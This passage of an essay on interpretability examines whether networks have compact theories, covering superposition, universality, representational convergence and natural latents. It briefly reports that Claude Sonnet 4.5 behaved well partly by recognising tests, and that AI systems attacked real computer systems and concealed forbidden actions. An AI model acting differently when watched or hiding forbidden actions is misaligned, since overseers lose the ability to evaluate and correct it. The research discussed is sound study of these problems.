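They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the network to random values. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the team's explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

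Some of these failures are better evidence about the tools than about networks. A map that looks much the same for a random network is a bad tool, however simple the network is inside. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without following molecules, so they don't reject every kind of theory. Their proposal is close to the coarse laws that Simon and colleagues hope for, although those laws would describe training.

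Google DeepMind's team has also given up on complete reverse-engineering, but makes more modest claims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", but that the team "can't rule out" success with more time and investment. Some of the team's reasons are technical. When researchers switch off one part of a network, for example, other parts may make up for it, which hides what the disabled part did. Models also increasingly solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning and using outside tools, so a full explanation has to cover much more than a single pass through the network. These obstacles make an explanation harder to find, but they don't show that none exists.

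Their other reasons are practical. They want research that becomes useful within about ten years, and preferably within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon. They have also found that research can be useful without completely explaining a model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model was good at recognising tests. Researchers then took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%.

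One footnote bears more directly on whether trained networks have a compact theory, though the team says its change of direction doesn't depend on the footnote's claim. The team thinks the main features of a network's behaviour come from structure that researchers can read, but that how well the network performs also depends on a great many "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It thinks interpretability has succeeded by studying the readable structure and has made little progress on the heuristics. If the team is right, a short theory might explain what a model tends to do, but not why it does it so well.

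Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prefers work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that a complete account has proven difficult, but several of the reasons for the change are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can't rely on reading it. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents need to be explained.

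All of this would be just as urgent if networks had a short explanation that nobody had found yet. Both teams changed direction after spending years on full understanding, which is some evidence that it is hard to reach but hardly any that it is impossible.

### "Already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had introduced the idea of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. He went back to InceptionV1 and blames its messy later layers on ordinary design problems, though he says weak tools made them look worse. Engineers have since found better ways to help deep layers learn. He reports that with these changes, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he retrained the original design, its deep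 layers still came out messy, so better tools can't fully explain the difference.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron. He found that the smaller networks instead used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a fair test of the two explanations, at least for this kind of network, and the result counts against superposition.

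He also has new explanations for the old examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain. In 2019 he and his colleague Chris Olah saw a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. He now says no later layer reads that combination. He thinks most other cases come from what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones, each developed from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

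Explanations like these are easy to find after the fact, because almost any two things have something in common. The V-shape explanation would be more convincing if it predicted which other objects activate the neuron.

Language models now look much more readable as well. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. That same year, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. But the models, the tools and the scoring all changed between 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is in the networks. Cammarata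 also warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could reasonably count as one job or three.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, applied stricter tests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero, the model's error in predicting text rose by just 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped the results by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, mostly had to do with Colorado and occasionally with tornadoes.

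AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate its strong activations. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

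The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A vague description like "something about chemistry" would distinguish a passage on acids from random passages, but not from other passages on chemistry. The repair test is harder, because the description must predict the neuron's activation token by token. A 2.9% rise in error may also hide a larger loss of ability, as Bushnaq warned about autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues also grant that some neurons have unrelated functions.

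Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases its output makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

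Superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. The layers of a language model communicate through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In Llama3-8B, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each share a list of only 4,096 numbers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in this stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, researchers who gave up on neurons were right that networks compress features but wrong about where it happens.

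The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes two critics of the optimistic account. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. This figure contradicts Cammarata's 90% less than it seems to, because researchers can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce a decision.

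testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a more specific objection in November 2026. People want to understand networks mainly because networks sometimes do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts Goodfire used to test its descriptions. The post proposes harder ones, such as nonsense, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and sequences with a made-up pattern that the model has to work out on the spot. It also suggests asking whether a description of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt would.

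The post calls for these experiments and doesn't report a failure. But the worry is realistic, because the BERT neuron's pattern vanished with a new set of sentences. Until someone runs such tests, Goodfire's results are best read as describing how neurons behave on the kinds of text it studied.

### Two networks, one picture

If training had put a tangle in a network, even a perfect tool would find it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tested whether training does this, using very small networks that each draw one picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked, the site made random changes to the networks behind them, and other visitors carried on from the results. One line of networks ended in a picture of a skull.

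Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train new networks to draw the same skull, and the pictures came out almost identical. In the network from Picbreeder, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. But in the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network works out the same thing more than once, for example by computing the left and right halves of a symmetrical face separately, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other.

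So a network's behaviour doesn't determine how orderly it is inside. Picbreeder relied on random changes. Most of Wolfram's experiments did too, but they found messy solutions. The difference may be that Wolfram selected for a fixed goal, while Picbreeder's visitors chose whatever looked interesting and built on it.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured too, but a network that learns a single picture is a poor guide to them. Such a network gains nothing from a part that opens mouths because it never sees another mouth, whereas a network that learns from millions of pictures can reuse that part constantly. Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 learned by ordinary training and is legible, so gradient descent doesn't always produce a tangle.

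### A legible list can still be long

A network could be like the Manhattan phone book, which is easy to read but has no compact theory. Llama3-8B has 458,752 neurons, so describing each in ten words would take about 4.6 million words, or 15,000 pages. That description would be nearly 600 times shorter than the weights, but no one could work out the model's behaviour from it, because it would leave out how strongly each neuron affects the others. Adding the connections would make it far longer.

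The list also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their error from rising more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's study. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The list also grew in Cammarata's image networks, where larger networks had many neurons for cars instead of one.

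Trigonometry generates the list for the modular addition network, but nobody has found a short rule that does this for a language model. The closest idea in Cammarata's essay is recursive generalization, which describes how neurons acquire their functions but not what those functions are. If it holds up, it will be part of a theory of learning, and we will still need the 458,752 descriptions to say what one particular network has learned.

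## Do different networks converge on the same internal structure?

*Universality* is the claim that differently trained networks learn the same features, circuits or representations. When networks of the same design start from different random weights, whatever they have in common after training must come from something they share, such as the data, the architecture or the learning rule. Universality matters for a compact theory because the starting weights are billions of random numbers, which have no short description. If they don't affect some part of the finished network, a theory of that part can ignore them, and it will be shorter than a full description of any one network.

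The structure that different networks share may still take a very long description, since the networks could all have memorised the same phone book. A computer could reproduce that structure by running the training recipe, so its shortest description is no longer than the recipe. But the recipe includes the training data, which for a language model is an enormous amount of text.

Networks can also share some parts of their internal structure but not others. Two image classifiers might share a feature for dogs but not the circuit that computes it, if one builds the feature from snouts and ears and the other from fur. Or they might have no matching neurons but still represent the same pictures as similar, so that only their overall representations agree.

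### Curves and card shuffles

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as a deliberately speculative claim. They had found that four image classifiers with different designs all had neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. All four also had a less obvious kind of neuron that responds to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

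They called this evidence anecdotal. A neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs will often respond to the same pictures, so a correlation between neurons doesn't show that they detect the same thing. To test universality properly, researchers would need to establish what several features do, then show that those same features recur in many networks and that similar weights connect them. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that these stopped changing every year. We would also expect networks to agree most on curves and edges, since almost any system that recognises objects can use them.

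In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) ran a stricter test on tasks whose possible solutions mathematicians had already catalogued. One task was to combine shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as doing one of the 120. The network receives the names of two shuffles, a and b, and has to name their combination, ab. Adding hours on a clock is the same kind of task.

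Mathematicians can assign a grid of numbers to each shuffle so that multiplying the grids for a and b gives the grid for ab. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks learn such grids, multiply them, and score each possible answer c by the shuffle left over after doing ab and then undoing c. With the "standard" type of grid, the score is the number of cards that the leftover shuffle keeps in place, minus one. If c is right, all five cards stay in place and the score is 4. If c is off by one swap, three cards stay and the score is 2. The "sign" type gives 1 if the leftover shuffle amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. If the two types count equally, the right answer gets 5 and an answer that is one swap off gets 1.

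Six types of grid are useful for this task. In 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, networks most often learned two types, usually sign and standard. But some learned other types or more than two, and they did not always learn the simplest ones. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general method on seven tasks and in two architectures. They call this *weak universality*, meaning that networks share a general method but differ in the features they learn. They found evidence against *strong universality*, in which every network would learn the same features.

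For a compact theory, weak universality is almost as good as strong universality. Six binary digits, one for each type, can record which of the six types a network has learned. The theory then consists of one method, a short list of types, and a record of which types each network learned. Nobody has such a list for language models.

The middle step of the explanation is less well supported than the rest. In the neurons that handle the standard grids, the product of the two grids accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity. The product clearly matters, because removing it ruins the network's performance, but the scores alone can't show how the neurons compute it. The networks might therefore share less of their method than their scores suggest.

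### Pictures and captions

Most tasks have no catalogue of solutions, so researchers compare whole representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations the network produces at some layer. Researchers can compare which inputs each network represents similarly, rather than comparing the lists number by number, because the fifth neuron in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron in another.

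*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained only on images with networks trained only on text. It proposes that networks with different data, goals and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the world they depict is the real thing.

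They measured similarity by giving pictures to an image network and the pictures' captions to a language model, then checking whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both. Here is an invented example with four items and one neighbour each:

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | Yes |
| Husky | Wolf | Wolf | Yes |
| Poodle | Lamb | Husky | No |
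| Lamb | Poodle | Wolf | No |

The image network puts the poodle next to the lamb because both are white and curly, while the language model puts it next to another dog. Two of the four neighbours match, so the score is 0.5. Picking neighbours at random would give 1/3 on average.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and compared each one's ten nearest neighbours across networks. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the image networks. Among 78 image networks, the more capable ones were also more similar to each other. But the match between language and vision reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

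They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to fit their data with simple functions when complex ones would fit equally well. They also give a mathematical argument about networks that learn to tell things that occur together from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, such a network ends up with

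similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose forks appear in 1% of scenes, knives in 1%, and both in 0.5%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes, so they occur together 50 times as often as chance. A complete set of photographs and a complete set of written descriptions would both give the figure 50, so both networks would place forks and knives equally close together.

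This would be a compact theory of what such networks learn, though the table of probabilities it refers to could be very long because the world is so varied. The argument also depends on pictures and text containing the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most captions leave out details that are visible in the picture, such as forks.

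### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks organise their inputs in the same way, we should be able to match up their representations without being told which items correspond, much as we could match two unlabelled maps by their coastlines. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent whole passages of text. They gave their system, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so vec2vec had no matching pairs to learn from.

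The system learns to translate under several constraints. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating an embedding there and back must produce roughly the original embedding, and embeddings of similar passages must stay similar. Jha and colleagues tested the system on new passages, using models built on different underlying networks. Out of about 8,000 embeddings, the correct one was closest to the translation 82 to 100% of the time, whereas random guessing would almost never find it.

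This is more impressive than a similarity score, because a translator can't work unless the models share some structure. But the models were all trained on text, and the result weakened on less familiar material. On medical records, accuracy between models of different types ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried to match image and other non-text networks to language models without paired examples. They succeeded on one collection of everyday photographs and failed on four other datasets, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans.

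### How much of the similarity is real?

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what networks learn. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, larger networks have longer lists of activations, and some measures give longer lists higher scores even when the lists are unrelated. Second, larger networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so the larger pair has more chances to get a high score by luck.

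Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure many times. They then set the zero point at τ, a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

If the real score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

The correction greatly changed the results for measures that compare the whole layout of a representation. On the best known of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge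 on which items are near each other but not on a single overall geometry.

The main results of Huh and colleagues still hold after this correction because they were based on nearest neighbours. The stronger idea that the networks are converging on the same map loses support. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global structure.

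Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then tested whether networks still share nearest neighbours in larger collections. Among only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other vehicle, and two networks can agree on it for lack of alternatives. Among millions, the image network can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours between image and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more.

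The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. So language and image networks seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to image networks as they get better at reasoning and knowledge tests.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces that last result to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. With detailed captions written by people, similarity still correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge (0.66 across 21 language models), but not significantly with scores on school mathematics problems, which depend less on knowing what the world looks like. These comparisons also used 1,024 items, so they don't show agreement on fine detail. Koepke and colleagues had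 tried richer captions too, and found that extra length stopped helping at 100 to 250 words.

Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the similarity, although the language models' representations have 1,536 to 5,120. A theory of this shared part might well be compact. It would explain why both kinds of network represent cars and lorries as similar, but not how either kind distinguishes one car from another.

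### The same representation, different computations

Even networks with identical representations can compute different functions. Suppose networks A and B each receive two numbers, x and y, and store them unchanged as (x, y), but A then adds them and B subtracts them. Networks can also compute the same function with different representations. Suppose network C stores (x + y, 0) and outputs the first number. It computes the same sum as A, but it stores the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) both as (3, 0), while A keeps them distinct.

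In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) proved that this separation is general in two-layer networks that use only multiplication and addition, and found it in simulations of more complicated networks. But they also found that networks that keep working when their weights change slightly at random have much less freedom in how they represent a task. If training favours such networks, their representations may be similar because the networks are robust, not only because they do the same job.

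*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which similar representations do limit how different the explanations of two networks can be. One condition is that researchers can recover the parts of the circuit from the representation. The example fails this condition because researchers can't tell from the stored numbers alone whether the next step is addition or subtraction.

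Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for this separation in 16 language models answering 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its activations first indicated whether it would answer correctly. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but produce answers differently.

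They used the uncorrected scores that Gröger and colleagues warn about, and in one comparison untrained networks scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Similar architectures could produce much of the similarity, or the measure could be inflated. Inflation from long lists is less likely to explain the drop between early and late layers, since lists within one model usually have the same length throughout. But late layers also prepare the next token, and different models divide text into different tokens, so the drop may partly reflect differences in how models write an answer rather than how they reach it.

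### Separating the explanations

The networks in all these studies have a lot in common besides the world they describe. Most language models share an architecture and much of their training text, and even separate collections of photographs and text reflect what people find worth recording. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, because some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations.

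A few existing experiments vary one factor at a time. In one described by Huh and colleagues, researchers used a simple learned link to connect part of a network trained on pictures of objects to part of a network trained on pictures of places. The combined network still worked well, so networks can learn similar representations from different datasets. However, both datasets contained photographs taken by people, and both networks had the same general type of architecture.

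A better experiment would use simulated worlds, where researchers control every regularity. Some networks would have the same architecture but train on data from different parts of a world, and others would train on the same data but have different architectures. Some would receive only camera images and others only sonar echoes. Others would train in a second world with the same objects but different rules. If architecture causes the similarity, networks with the same design should resemble each other even across the two worlds, and perhaps before training. If shared data causes it, the similarity should fall when the datasets don't overlap. If the structure of the world causes it, the similarity should persist when the data, architecture and sensor change, but not when the rules do.

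To find out whether the networks also share a computation, researchers would have to change parts of them and check the effects. They could explain how one network makes a decision, use a translation like vec2vec to find the corresponding parts of another, and predict how changing those parts will alter the second network's answers to unfamiliar problems. If the networks share only an encoding, the translation will work but the predictions will often fail.

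The same simulation could test whether the shared part is compact. Researchers could add thousands of new objects to the world without changing its rules. The description of what the networks share should hardly grow if they share a few principles, but it should get longer with every new object if they share a list.

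## Does the world supply abstractions that any capable mind would use?

One possible reason that different networks share some of their structure is that the world is easier to summarise in some ways than in others. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed this idea into the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, such as trees and cars.

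A 100-gram steel gear contains about 10^24 atoms, all vibrating. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, we need only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. The other details rarely matter elsewhere because noise and chaos wipe them out. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, a tiny uncertainty about their positions grows with every collision, until we have no idea where any of them are. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so these are all we can predict about the distant future from an early measurement.

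On this view, the compact theory describes the world rather than the mind. One number could summarize the gear's motion even if nobody had ever thought about gears. If Wentworth is right, we could predict many of a mind's concepts by studying its surroundings, without knowing how the mind works inside. The no free lunch theorems imply that a general learner needs a world with some kind of regularity, and the hypothesis describes one possible kind.

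However, the list of summaries can be very long even if each summary is short. A one-page definition of "natural abstraction" might pick out millions of separate concepts, from snow to carburettors. We would then have a compact theory of what makes a concept good, but not of everything a capable mind knows.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) mentions as everyday evidence for shared concepts that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. This would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before they heard the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence about nonhuman minds, because babies and their parents have similar brains.

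### Two conditions

A *latent* is a quantity that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a collection of sunflowers and tulips. Height and colour are correlated across the whole collection, but not within either species. So once we know a plant's species, knowing its colour doesn't help us predict its height. We can also work out the species from either colour or height, because any red plant is a tulip and any plant over 1.5 metres tall is a sunflower.

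Species is a *natural latent* here because it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that the parts are independent once we know the latent. *Redundancy* means that we can still recover the latent after removing any one part. If there are only two parts, each must therefore be enough to recover the latent by itself. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper requires each part to be enough even when there are many, as in a well-mixed bucket of water, where a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere.

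Mediation ensures that the latent contains enough information to explain the correlation, and redundancy keeps out extra detail. "Sunflower, 1.83 metres tall" would explain the correlation as "sunflower" does, but it fails redundancy because nobody could recover the height from the colour.

### Translating between two minds

Two minds can make exactly the same predictions with completely different latents, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. For two such minds, Alice and Bob, Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he has chosen. Their main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy.

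Suppose that two chunks of gas, X₁ and X₂, are independent given M, and that we can work out R, whether the gas is hot or cold, from either chunk alone. If R were still uncertain given M, there would be some chance that X₁ indicates hot gas and some chance that X₂ indicates cold gas. Since the chunks are independent given M, there would also be some chance of both at once. But this is impossible because both chunks always give the same value of R, so M must determine whether the gas is hot or cold.

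Real systems meet the conditions only approximately. If we measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, the theorem becomes

H(R|M) ≤ ε + δ₁ + δ₂

H(R|M) measures how uncertain we still are about R when we know M. ε is how much information X₁ and X₂ still share when we know M, and δ₁ and δ₂ measure how uncertain we still are about R after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, respectively.

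*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof. If we know M and then learn X₁, at most δ₁ bits of uncertainty about R remain, so our uncertainty before learning X₁ was at most δ₁ plus the information X₁ provided about R. That information is at most the information X₁ provides about X₂, which is ε, plus the uncertainty about R that would remain if we learned X₂ instead, which is at most δ₂. Given M, our uncertainty about R is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂ + ε bits.

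If Alice uses a natural latent, she can compute it from any latent Bob might have that makes the same parts independent. If both use natural latents, each can compute the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since either makes the parts independent, so Alice has the guarantee only if she can recover her latent from each part alone.

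The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts, and small errors in this assumption can matter a lot. Suppose they each have a file of a million random binary digits. Alice is almost certain that the files are copies, Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a chance of 1 in 2^50. Comparing the first 100 digits would bring them into agreement. Until then, Alice needs a latent of a million digits to explain what the files have in common, while Bob needs none.

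### A thousand coin flips

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally likely. We flip it 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as two parts. If the first half contains 400 heads, we expect about 400 in the second half too. But if we already know that the bias is 0.8, we learn nothing more about the second half from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

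The bias also satisfies redundancy almost perfectly. Each head multiplies the odds of a bias of 0.8 rather than 0.2 by four, and each tail divides them by four. With 400 heads and 100 tails, the odds are 4^300 to 1, or about 10^180 to 1. On average, seeing half the flips leaves less than 10^−48 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

Now suppose Alice thinks in terms of the bias, while Bob remembers the number of heads in the first half, say 397. Bob's latent also makes the halves independent, because the order of the flips in the first half gives no information about the second. Alice can translate his 397 into a bias of 0.8. But Bob can't get his number from Alice's latent, or from the second half, which might contain 405 heads. His number depends on chance in the first half as well as on the bias.

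If we treated each of the 1,000 flips as a separate part, we could still recover the bias from any 999 of them, but not from a single flip. The proven error bounds also get worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the flips.

They work through a harder case in which the bias can be anything between 0 and 1 and there are two batches of 1,000 flips. It is easy to guess from the second batch whether the first was mostly heads. The average uncertainty is only 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By their theorem, the exact bias therefore determines whether the first batch was mostly heads to within about 0.12 bits. But "mostly heads" is not a natural latent here. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both give mostly heads, so even if we know the flips were mostly heads, we can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first.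 We could divide the biases into narrower ranges, but then more coins would fall near a boundary, where the two batches might point to different ranges.

### When there is no natural latent

With only two flips of the coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8, there is no natural latent. Suppose either flip alone determined the latent. Because either result on the first flip can occur with either result on the second, every result would have to give the same value. A latent that never varies couldn't explain why the flips match 68% of the time rather than 50%. The bias does explain this, but seeing one flip only reduces our uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

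The two halves of 500 flips have no exact natural latent either, because every sequence of flips is possible, but the error is too small to matter. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that even slight noise can eliminate an exact natural latent. If Alice and Bob hold identical copies of a random binary digit, that digit is an exact natural latent. If Bob's copy has a 1% chance of being replaced by a new random digit, there is no longer an exact natural latent, although the copies still share about 0.95 bits of information.

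Continuous quantities cause a problem that is harder to remove. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with a small, bell-shaped error, and the temperatures themselves follow a bell curve. Once we know the temperature, the readings are independent. But each reading tells us something about the temperature that the other doesn't, so averaging them gives a better estimate than either alone. A single reading falls short by about half a bit, however accurate the thermometers are. *Two classical answers* reports that no other variable that makes the readings exactly independent can avoid this shortfall. Half a bit matters little if the readings share 20 bits of information, but a lot if they share only one.

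### What happened in 2026

Some latents satisfy only a weaker form of redundancy. Suppose your mirror fogs up at about the same temperatures that give you goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two occur together. Once you have seen the mirror, you still don't know the exact temperature, but checking your skin adds almost nothing to what you know about it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, posted in August 2025, offered a proof that whenever a latent like this exists, there is also a latent that each part nearly determines. In this example, that second latent would be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror.

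A step in the proof was invalid, and the authors couldn't repair it, but they published a new proof in August 2026. The result is useful because researchers can test data for the weaker kind of latent fairly easily, by looking for three variables each of which makes the other two independent. If they find that kind of latent, the result implies that a simpler summary exists, though it concerns data and not what a mind learns from them.

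### From theorems to trained networks

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divided the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and found that the theorems available then directly supported few of them. No theorem showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions, or even that the summaries are short. Wentworth had written that the claim about short summaries was basically proven, but later conceded that this was too strong.

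The theorems also don't explain why people have the particular concepts they do. We can recover a gear's temperature and its speed of rotation from any small patch of it, but we can equally recover the temperature plus three times the speed. Two such mixtures can contain the same information as temperature and speed, so a definition based only on information can't favour one pair over the other. Wentworth's claim about human concepts needs an explanation of why people have words for temperature and speed but not for the mixtures.

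Information can also be present but impossible to use. Chan and colleagues give the example of a function that a computer can easily calculate but can't reverse in a practical amount of time. If Bob stores the species of a plant in this scrambled form, with enough random digits mixed in, his latent still determines Alice's, but she might need longer than the age of the universe to read it. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it. The success of vec2vec suggests that real networks don't scramble their representations this badly, at least when they're all trained on text.

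Another objection is that the answer depends on how we divide the world into parts. To adapt an example from Chan and colleagues, suppose one coin toss puts the midpoint between two particles at +10 or −10, and another decides which particle is one unit to its left and which is one unit to its right. If our parts are the particles' positions, each position reveals both tosses. A particle at 9, for instance, must be to the left of a midpoint at +10, so its partner is at 11. The natural latent then contains two bits. Physicists also describe pairs of particles by their midpoint and the signed distance between them. If we use those as our parts, they are independent, and the natural latent is empty.

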